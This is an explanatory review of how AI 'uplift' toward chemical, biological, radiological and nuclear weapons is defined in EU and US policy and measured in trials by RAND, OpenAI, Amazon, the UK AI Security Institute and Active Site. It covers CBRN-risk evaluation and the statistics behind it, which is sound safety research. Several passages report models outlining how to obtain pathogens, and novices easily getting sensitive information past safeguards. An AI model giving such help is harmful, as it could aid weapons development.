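# AI and the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: how uplift is measured and acted on

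## What has to be judged: which barriers stand in the way, and for whom

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons have stayed rare partly because few people know how to make them. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can explain much of the science involved, and since about 2023 governments and AI companies have worried that these models will let less skilled people get further. A much-used statement of this concern is Recital 110 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which lists "the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered" among the CBRN dangers that need attention, including barriers to the development, design, acquisition and use of weapons.

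A recital imposes no duty on anyone. It belongs to the preamble, where the legislators give their reasons, and the EU's drafting manual, the *Joint Practical Guide*, forbids drafters to put binding rules there. In *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and that nobody can rely on it to depart from an act's provisions. Where an article is ambiguous, however, courts look to the recitals for its purpose, according to the explanatory notes to Britain's *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018*. Recital 110 can therefore help in interpreting the AI Act's articles on systemic risk, but model developers' duties come from those articles.

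The United States used nearly the same formula. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), defined a class of "dual-use foundation models" partly by their potential for "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. A model counted even if its developer had fitted safeguards, so the definition depended on what the model could do without them. Executive Order 14148 revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House reported to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). Some of the revoked order's tasks closely resemble tasks in Executive Order 14409 of 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

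The American text specifies whose barriers are lowered (non-experts') and, loosely, by how much ("substantially"). The European text specifies neither, and both texts omit the baseline against which the change would be measured.

### Uplift is a difference

Researchers fill that gap with the term uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Let p(model) be the share of people who succeed with the model and p(internet) the share who succeed with the internet alone. Uplift is then either

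p(model) − p(internet)  or  p(model) ÷ p(internet).

The choice between reporting a difference and reporting a ratio matters when success is rare. A rise from 1 per cent to 3 per cent is only two percentage points, but it triples the number of successes, from ten to thirty if a thousand people tried. The ratio, however, is undefined when nobody in the control group (the participants who work without the model) succeeds.

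An invented example shows why testers have to subtract what people can do without the model. Suppose a company puts fifty questions about some hazardous task to its model, and a specialist marks all fifty answers correct. The company then gives the same questions to forty novices. Twenty use the model and average 46 correct answers. The other twenty use a search engine and also average 46, because the answers are in textbooks and on public websites. The difference is zero and the ratio is one, so the model gives no uplift on this task, even though it answered every question correctly. If the search group had needed three days and the model group an afternoon, there would be uplift in speed, so a tester has to decide beforehand what counts as doing better. Conversely, a model that fails half the questions could give a good deal of uplift if nobody can find the answers to the other half by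 searching.

Something close to the invented case has happened. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led from Amazon, had 527 non-experts write attack plans across the four weapon classes, with a pre-release model or with ordinary internet search. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which were which. They also judged how often the model's instruction reached the level of an expert teacher:

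| Weapon class | Instruction rated expert-level or better | Material uplift over internet search |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

Chemical and radiological instruction got almost identical marks, but only radiological instruction came with material uplift. By "material" Gupta and colleagues meant a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people who planned from scratch with the model and for people who used it to revise a plan they already had. A "no" in the last column means the result missed this threshold, so there may still have been some gain. The chemical plans, for instance, improved somewhat on the operational side when people revised them. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are expert guesses about what would have worked.

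### Where the barrier stands in each class

The path to a weapon has roughly four stages: planning, acquiring what the plan requires, producing the weapon, and delivering it. A person has to complete all four, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given that the person has completed the earlier ones.

Some made-up figures show what follows. Let the chances be 0.5 for planning, 0.2 for acquisition, 0.02 for production and 0.5 for delivery. The product is 0.001, or one in a thousand. A model that makes planning perfect raises the total to two in a thousand, and it can never do more than that through planning, because planning was already half solved. A model that raises production from 0.02 to 0.2 lifts the total tenfold. In general, help at one stage can multiply the overall chance by at most one divided by that stage's present chance, so the room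 for uplift is greatest where the barrier is highest. (Real projects allow second attempts, which the simple product leaves out.)

The highest barrier differs by class of weapon, though this is a rule of thumb that no one has measured as such. For nuclear weapons, the main obstacle is getting controlled material, which states produce and guard and which explanation cannot replace. Gupta and colleagues built this into their nuclear scenario, where participants planned to obtain and smuggle material but never reached the stage of building a device. For radiological weapons, which spread radioactive contamination without a nuclear explosion, the main obstacle is getting a strong enough source. For chemical weapons, it is getting precursors, many of which are under export and treaty controls, and producing the weapon in quantity without disastrous harm to the producer. For biological weapons,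 it is laboratory skill.

If that sorting is about right, a good plan is probably not the main barrier to radiological weapons, the only class with material uplift on paper in the Amazon result. Better plans are still unwelcome, but they do little to make a radioactive source easier to get.

Biology has drawn most of the research, partly because its barriers include skill and know-how. An AI assistant might lower those barriers, but it can't unlock a store of uranium. How far it can lower them is disputed, since much laboratory skill is tacit, learned by practice and from other people. In *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity*, which Portside reprinted in 2026, the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes that one of the big unanswered questions is how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is bench skill, equipment and time for repeated attempts. She writes that AI mainly helps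 with the knowledge.

The other reason is scale. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, notes that biological agents may pass from person to person, so their risks may exceed those of chemical agents. The quantity released limits the harm from a chemical agent, but not the harm from an epidemic. Security specialists seem to agree that biological risks rank above chemical ones. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 specialists, and 70 per cent thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Their top concern was biology capable of causing a pandemic, ahead of chemical attacks. Executive Order 14110 also emphasised biological weapons. Its definition covered all four CBRN classes,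 but biological weapons were the only class included in the interim reporting rule, which applied until official testing guidance appeared. The rule also covered companies' test results on matters outside CBRN, such as software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

Chemical risk evaluations have received less attention than biological ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers. Most studies of uplift test only biology, and their results can't be assumed to hold for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the Amazon study, which tested all four, biology showed the least uplift.

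### Whose barrier, and to which threat

A barrier that stops a first-year student may not stop a virologist. The literature covers four kinds of actor: novices, trained scientists working alone, organised groups and state programmes.

Studies usually test novices, but the term covers people with different amounts of training. For the chemical, biological and radiological classes, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in a relevant subject and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in it. They set no minimum for the nuclear class. A study of people with no science training could get different results.

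Even the known groups that had trained people struggled. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, had a virologist with a doctorate as its lead scientist and failed to produce biological weapons. Sandbrink attributes part of that failure to gaps in the scientist's knowledge and to laboratory problems that an AI assistant might have helped with, but grants that there were other causes. The need to coordinate large teams in secret held back even the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. For states, another obstacle has sometimes been that the finished weapon was of little use. The United States left the bioweapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed its own troops. A tool that made agents more predictable could make such weapons more useful to a state, but a chatbot that teaches undergraduate microbiology would not.

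This last point raises a second distinction, between wider access to known threats and the creation of new ones. Sandbrink argues that language models mostly spread existing capabilities to more people, while biological design tools (models trained on biological data such as protein sequences) increase the maximum harm that already skilled people could cause. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI can sign, covers both effects. Its CBRN entry lists lower barriers to entry for malicious actors or, alternatively, a significant increase in the impact they could achieve. Recital 110 and the American order mention only the barriers.

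The line between the two technologies has blurred since 2023. Developers now put chat interfaces on design software, and general-purpose agents can operate specialised tools for their users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little research on how much more accessible this makes the tools, and calls the effect on overall risk unclear, particularly for novices compared with experts. However, a consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in April 2026, cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), warned that better AI performance at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. New threats are also hard to measure. Where nobody has yet succeeded by any means, the baseline is close to zero, and a trial with novices would show almost nothing about how much the tool helps a specialist.

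The table below applies these distinctions to a single imaginary model and a biological weapon. The entries are illustrations and not findings.

| Does the model give uplift to... | Planning, known threat | Production, known threat | Design of a new threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| a novice? | Yes: it assembles what they would miss | No: they lack the hands-on skill | No: they could not test a design |
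| a trained scientist? | No: they know the literature | Yes: it shortens troubleshooting | Some |
| an organised group? | Little | Yes, if a specialism is missing | Some |
| a state programme? | No | No: it employs specialists | Yes |

Whether this model gives uplift depends on the cell, so two experts who disagree about a real model may simply have different rows in mind. But there is also a substantive dispute, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a continuing debate over whether harmful capabilities mainly make experienced actors more efficient or mainly enable people with little prior knowledge. The answer affects policy because novices are numerous and states are few. A small rise in a tiny chance of success across very many people is a different problem from a large gain for a handful of laboratories.

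### History: how the worry arose in 2022 and 2023

The first widely cited warning came in 2022, when Urbina and colleagues showed that an AI tool for drug discovery, rather than a chatbot, could generate designs for plausible new toxic chemicals. The designs existed only on a computer, far from production, and the people running the tool were professionals.

Language models entered the discussion with the spread of ChatGPT and the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. That June, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reported a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people, non-scientist students and instructors, had one hour to test whether GPT-4 and other chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate pathogens and described, in outline,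 how someone might obtain them. Safeguards only occasionally got in the way. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

The exercise could not support that conclusion. It showed roughly what people could find with a chatbot, but it had no control group to show what they could have found without one. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so some of what they found may not have come from the chatbots, and they had already heard experts lecture on biological risk. The chatbots pointed to laboratory protocols and gave troubleshooting advice for production, the stage where the barrier in biology is thought to be highest, but nobody tried any of it in a laboratory. Soice and colleagues acknowledged much of this.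 They called the work a qualitative exercise without rigorous experiments or detailed records, and wrote that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through causing a pandemic, but they published because the result worried them.

The models used in that classroom are several generations old, so the exercise is not evidence about current models in either direction. Sandbrink, writing the same month, pointed out that a comparison with the internet was missing, described the risks as still largely speculative, and called for carefully designed studies of how much uplift AI systems provide over an internet search.

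## Testing on paper: studies of plans, protocols and answers

Two studies from January 2024 compared using a language model with using the internet alone, which the MIT classroom exercise had not done. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared attack plans from teams with and without a language model. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* made the same comparison using answers from individual biologists and students.

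Both are written-task studies, in which participants hand in plans, protocols or answers for specialists to mark, and nobody carries anything out. The format keeps people away from dangerous material and can cover stages, such as acquisition, that nobody could safely rehearse. But the results depend heavily on how the testers set up the study.

### Six design choices

Testers have chosen different kinds of participants. RAND suggested that each main team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. The second group had a median age of 25 and was more educated than OpenAI expected, so the company drew no strong conclusions about students in general. Gupta and colleagues left trained scientists out of the Amazon study partly because company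 policies concern people whom a model newly enables, which is a sound reason. They also argued that experts can already plan an attack, so including them would inflate the measured effect. That argument is weaker, because what experts already know cancels out if the groups with and without the model both include them.

The control group can usually use the internet, but search engines now put AI answers above their results. OpenAI disqualified control participants who used generative AI, and a proctor watched the experts' screens. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues told their control group to switch off AI summaries, but could not rule out that some people used a model elsewhere. Any AI use by the control group improves its results and makes uplift look smaller.

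Researchers can test a model with its safeguards, which shows roughly what the public can get, or without them, which shows what could come out if they failed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. RAND left the safeguards on, and one of its two models refused so many detailed questions that the teams went back to searching the web. OpenAI gave its experts a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, but gave the students the ordinary one. So if the experts gained more than the students, that may be because they knew more biology or because they met fewer refusals.

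Time limits vary a great deal. RAND's teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person, and OpenAI's participants had five hours. A real attacker might have months, but it isn't obvious whether a longer limit would raise or lower the measured uplift. With more time, people with only a search engine may find what a model supplies in a minute, but people with a model can also check its answers and ask again.

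Graders should not know which answers had AI help. OpenAI hid this from its graders, and Amazon's facilitators also removed phrases that revealed AI use. Differences in style can remain, though. Answers from people with GPT-4 tended to be longer, and OpenAI suspected that part of the gain in completeness came from people writing more down rather than finding more.

Finally, testers should fix the decision rule before they see any results. Otherwise they can pick whichever measure or cut-off gives the answer they prefer. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 for accuracy as concerning, but admitted that nobody knew how large a gain would be dangerous.

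### RAND and OpenAI in 2024

RAND's study used four fictional scenarios and fifteen teams of three people. The main comparison covered twelve of the teams, three for each scenario. One of the three had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models from summer 2023, which RAND did not name. Eight specialists scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores into a "viability" score, the square root of their product, so that a plan that was strong on one measure and very weak on the other would score low.

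Plans made with the internet but no model averaged 3.52, and plans made with a model averaged 3.30. The 0.22-point difference had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 64 per cent of the time. No plan was good enough to count as satisfactory.

The results from the three remaining teams are only weak evidence. Two teams had almost no experience of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last. The third team knew language models very well but had no background in biology or operations, and it got the highest score. Only four specialists marked its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's success to diligent reading of scientific papers, not to the model. They concluded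 that the make-up of a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

OpenAI set five tasks, one for each stage from the initial idea to release. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so that no participant learned a complete process. On a 10-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 respectively. Neither group finished the tasks faster with the model.

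None of these gains was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of tests because running many tests can produce some positive results by chance. OpenAI added in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only thing tested.

Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to the correction. The correction guards against false alarms, but OpenAI wanted the study to work as a tripwire and wrote that, in such a test, missing a danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm.

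Walsh argued that both organisations had overstated their results, because they measured planning and access to information, not the ability to make a weapon. Walsh pointed out that the same differences could have been statistically significant with many more participants. A single score also doesn't show why someone failed. Under OpenAI's marking scheme, someone who missed an early step got no credit for correct later ones, and could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. RAND didn't name its models, so nobody could connect its results to the properties of a particular model. Walsh also faulted OpenAI for using a single threat scenario, but that criticism seems mistaken, because the study had five tasks with five agents.

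### What a small study can miss

Walsh's point about numbers can be made exact. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With two groups of n people each, the smallest difference that a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is about

d ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n) = 2.8 × √(2/n)

where d is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. The term √(2/n) is the standard error, the typical amount by which chance alone separates two group averages. A difference has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The extra 0.84 raises the chance of getting there from a half to 80 per cent.

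OpenAI had 25 people in each group, so √(2/25) is 0.28 and the detectable effect, d, is about 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call large. Detecting an effect of 0.5 takes 63 people per group, and 0.2 takes 392. The formula is only approximate for OpenAI, which used one-sided tests, which make effects easier to detect, and a correction for multiple comparisons, which makes them harder to detect. If the correction covered fifty comparisons (five measures on five tasks in two cohorts), the detectable effect was about 1.1 standard deviations.

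RAND's study was even less able to detect an effect. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so a difference had to reach about 1.0 points to be statistically significant. Mouton and colleagues said their sample could detect a change of 1.0 points, but a true effect of that size would have missed significance about half the time. The models would have had to improve the plans by about 1.4 points to give the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, on a scale where the average plan scored 3.4.

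A non-significant result therefore did not rule out uplift. Suppose that the students' accuracy scores in OpenAI's study had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a figure made up for illustration. The 95 per cent confidence interval around their gain of 0.25 would then run from about −0.6 to 1.1, so the data would be consistent with a small loss, no effect, or a gain larger than the experts'. A study this small will usually find nothing significant whether the model gives modest uplift or none. RAND's result is evidence against very large uplift from the models of 2023 with their safeguards on, and so are the chat logs. Neither study provides much evidence about models released since.

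### Later studies: odds, scores and benchmarks

Studies of newer models have found larger effects. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts who used leading models to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as people who had only the internet. The confidence interval is 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

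The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and 4.7 times the odds is not 4.7 times as many successes. How many more people succeed depends on how many would have succeeded anyway:

| Success with the internet alone | Success at 4.7 times the odds | Ratio of success rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 | 3.5 points |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 | 34 points |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 | 32 points |

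The UK AI Security Institute gives the odds ratio but not the success rates, so any of these rows could match the actual results, including the first, in which nearly everyone still fails.

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight biosecurity benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). Participants with access to several leading 2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. About 90 per cent said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

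Baseline scores on such benchmarks are low. Several require participants to identify every correct statement in a list, and on one of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, experts average only 22 per cent. A novice whose score rose from 5 to 21 per cent would have improved fourfold and nearly matched the experts, but would still be getting about four in five questions wrong.

It is also unclear what the 4.16 is a ratio of. Zhang and colleagues call it accuracy, but the largest gain they describe on any single benchmark is about fourfold. An average of score ratios can't exceed the largest one. Rounding might explain the discrepancy, or the figure may be an odds ratio from their statistical model, in which case the gain in accuracy was smaller.

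The comparison with experts also needs care, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no language model, while the novices had ample time. Only ten people, none with a science background, did the multiple-choice and short written tasks, and a few participants found some of the questions online. On a long virology task, the testers gave the novices the key scientific paper, which probably shrank the effect. Despite these limitations, a gain this large is hard to explain without some uplift on questions of this kind. Whether it carries over to laboratory work is a separate question, which trials such as Active Site's have since tested.

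Developers also run their own trials, often very small ones. For Claude 4, Anthropic had groups of eight to ten people spend up to two days on an acquisition plan, using models with the safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the results, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Gupta and colleagues list scores of 2.53 times the control group's for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These are ratios of scores, not odds. By the power formula, groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of at least 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

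*RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, describes a later virology trial in which participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Claude Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. These figures show progress between models, not uplift over the internet. Participants made fewer errors with the older Opus than with the newer one, which suggests a lot of noise.

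Some recent evidence on uplift consists of experts' opinions. For the September 2026 system card of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to develop scenarios with the model and rate its uplift from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Such ratings can capture things that a marking scheme misses, but they have no control group, and three chemists who disagree this much can't settle how much the model helps. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision urged Anthropic to scale up its evaluations with human participants. Developers don't always wait for such evidence. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the company applied stronger safeguards to the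 product without definitive proof that it could help novices.

Benchmark scores for a model working alone are easier to get. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, against the experts' 0.22. On the UK institute's own biology questions, where people with doctorates score about 40 per cent, the best models beat them by up to 60 per cent. No novices took part in these tests, so they don't measure uplift. In Zhang's study, models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so people were failing to get or recognise the best answers. Anthropic's testers saw something similar with Mythos 5.1. Its plans were too optimistic until someone challenged them, and users who didn't know enough to catch the errors tended to carry them forward.

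### Amazon's study of all four classes

The Amazon study, from July 2026, is much larger than earlier ones and has the most explicit decision rule. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, recruited 527, and split those working on each weapon class into three groups. The first group spent six hours writing a plan with internet search, then returned on a second day to revise it with the model for four hours. The second wrote a plan with search alone and did not return. The third had the model from the start.

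To test whether the model helped people create plans, Gupta and colleagues compared plans from the group that started with the model against everyone else's first-day plans. To test whether it helped with revising, they compared each of the first group's plans with its earlier version. But on the second day the first group had four more hours to work as well as the model. No group revised its plans with search alone, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra work rather than the model.

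The decision rule is met if at least one measure of plan quality shows material uplift in both comparisons. Material uplift means a gain that is statistically significant after correction and at least 10 per cent of the scale. The 10 per cent minimum prevents a large study from meeting the rule with a trivial gain. Requiring uplift in both comparisons makes the rule strict. If each comparison had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64 per cent of the time.

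For groups of unequal size, the power formula becomes 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). In biology, 49 people created plans with the model and 90 without it, so the smallest detectable effect was about half a standard deviation before any correction. That is much smaller than the effects RAND or OpenAI could detect, but Amazon's "no" for biological weapons does not rule out modest uplift.

Gupta and colleagues report that only the radiological class met the rule, but their written results don't establish this. The rule requires gains from both creating and revising plans with the model. For radiological plans, they describe significant gains on technical measures from creating, but don't report any from revising. One can't assume a gain from revising, because they also say that creating and revising showed significant changes in opposite directions in at least one class, which they don't name. Technical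 experts gave the radiological plans created with the model an average 28 per cent chance of successful delivery, and the revised ones only 17 per cent. Testing for a gain requires the scores of plans made without the model, and the lower average for revised plans is a reason to ask for that missing comparison. For now, the well-supported finding is that the model helped people create radiological plans.

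The radiological class also passed a separate check on reliability, though the bar was low. Gupta and colleagues compared the experts' estimates of the plans' chance of success with how often real plots led to the use of a weapon. Only 3 of 42 known radiological plots did, which set the bar at 7 per cent, and the experts gave plans made with the model an average chance of 23 per cent. For biological weapons, the bar was 26 per cent and the plans averaged 7 per cent. The check is therefore easiest to pass where real plotters failed most often. It also has no control group, so plans made with search alone might have passed too.

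Amazon then trained the model further against the radiological problem and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the modified model stayed below the thresholds in a retest. They give no scores or group sizes for the retest, so readers cannot tell how small an effect it could have detected.

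## Testing at the bench: tacit knowledge, laboratory trials and real cases

The large gains in written-task studies matter only if people can turn a better plan into laboratory work. Sceptics argue that text isn't enough for this, because weapons programmes have mostly stalled for lack of practical skill and organisation, not information. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives a Soviet example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Russian institute designed a biological weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff could not make the weapon from these, and they took five years to achieve production. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment and conditions then took another three years of tests, and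 the result still differed from the original.

On this account, the tacit knowledge that protocols leave out lies in individuals' habits, which they may not know they have, in teams, which can break up, and in the way an organisation runs its work. Covert groups have particular trouble building up this knowledge because secrecy hinders learning. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, novices using an AI model have the further problem that they can't tell when its advice is wrong.

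The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 1995, after interviewing weapons designers. The designers relied on judgement learned from older colleagues and from tests, so a long enough break in design work might partly "uninvent" the bomb. Kathleen Vogel, who later advised the largest laboratory trial of AI assistance, has argued that published methods in biology also depend on craft that outsiders struggle to reproduce. Aum Shinrikyo's attempts at biological weapons fit this pattern, since they failed even with a trained virologist. But the cult did make a chemical weapon and killed people with it in Tokyo in 1995, so the barrier to chemical weapons was evidently lower.

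These histories are good evidence that documents were not enough, but weaker evidence of how high the barrier is for a small group today. The Soviet plant eventually succeeded, and its staff were trying to produce a weapon for an army. They also had no AI model to ask what had gone wrong.

### Can laboratory skill be put into words?

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey reply that much supposedly tacit knowledge can be put into words, so a model can pass it on. They conclude that models are "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". However, their evidence is examples of what models wrote, and sceptics say that good written answers are not enough.

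In a later reply, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio classify tacit knowledge by how long it takes to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to harm don't need it. As evidence that bench skills are within reach, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the thousands of students, some still at school, who enter a yearly competition in engineering organisms. Most of those students had teachers, though, and the dispute is over whether a model can replace a teacher.

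Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some tacit knowledge becomes explicit when scientists work side by side and talk, but does not accept that the rest can be reduced to tips. Before chatbots arrived, Revill and Jefferson took a position in between, arguing that information technology had eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge but not others.

This disagreement can be tested. If Brent and McKelvey are right, success at the bench should rise as models' advice becomes more accurate. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, novices should keep failing even with correct advice, and a human mentor should help them much more than a model does. An ideal trial would therefore include a group with a mentor and record whether each failure began with bad advice or with good advice carried out badly. The largest trial so far had no mentored group, but its records allow a partial check on the causes of failure.

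### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

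Participants got a goal for each of five tasks but no instructions, so they had to work out the method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks (keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site deliberately kept the tasks from forming a single process. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI, and the main measure, completion of all three core tasks, was recorded before the trial began.

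| Task | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The single-task rates come from Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The bottom row represents four people with AI and five without. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit AI cutting success by three quarters about as well as they fit AI more than doubling it.

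With so few successes, the trial could hardly have shown anything else. For a comparison of two success rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is about

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

for a two-sided 5 per cent test with 80 per cent power. Putting in 0.066 and 0.132 gives about 320 people per group, four times as many as Active Site had. The trial was not careless about this. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, for which 75 people per group are enough, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than their pilot work suggested. By their own later calculation, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

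Outside forecasters had also expected higher success rates. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions in general) before the results came out. The median forecast was 12 per cent success with the internet alone and 27 per cent with AI. Virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, predicting 30 and 40 per cent.

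The result contradicts the absolute gain in these forecasts but not the relative gain. The forecast rise from 12% to 27% is a gain of 15 percentage points, well outside the interval around the actual difference, which runs from roughly −9 to +6 points. That rise is also a 2.25-fold increase, which is inside the trial's interval for the ratio. So the trial is good evidence that these models did not enable a large share of novices to do the core tasks in eight weeks, but it leaves open whether they doubled a small chance of success.

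Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5 per cent probability that it helps at all. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because they chose it after the trial, and it estimates the effect on a single task rather than the whole sequence.

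Other results also suggest modest help. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, all but the final step of DNA assembly. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17.) An early lead tends to carry over, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so this is weaker evidence than 21 separate wins would be. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, against 62 per cent of the others (p = 0.025, not corrected for the number of tasks tested).

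Personal ability may have mattered more than the tools. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. If success at virus production and at DNA assembly had been unrelated, about 2 or 3 per cent of participants would have managed all three core tasks. The actual rates were about twice that, which suggests that the same few capable people succeeded at each task, whether or not they had AI.

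### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The trial's null result at first seemed to support the sceptics. In the DNA assembly task, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had apparently asked for the right ones, yet only 12 finished, which suggested that they knew what to do but couldn't do it.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND. Many participants had requested several pieces of DNA of which only some were correct, and 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who had a workable plan, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 per cent rather than 21. Choosing the pieces is a computational task that needs no manual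 skill. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

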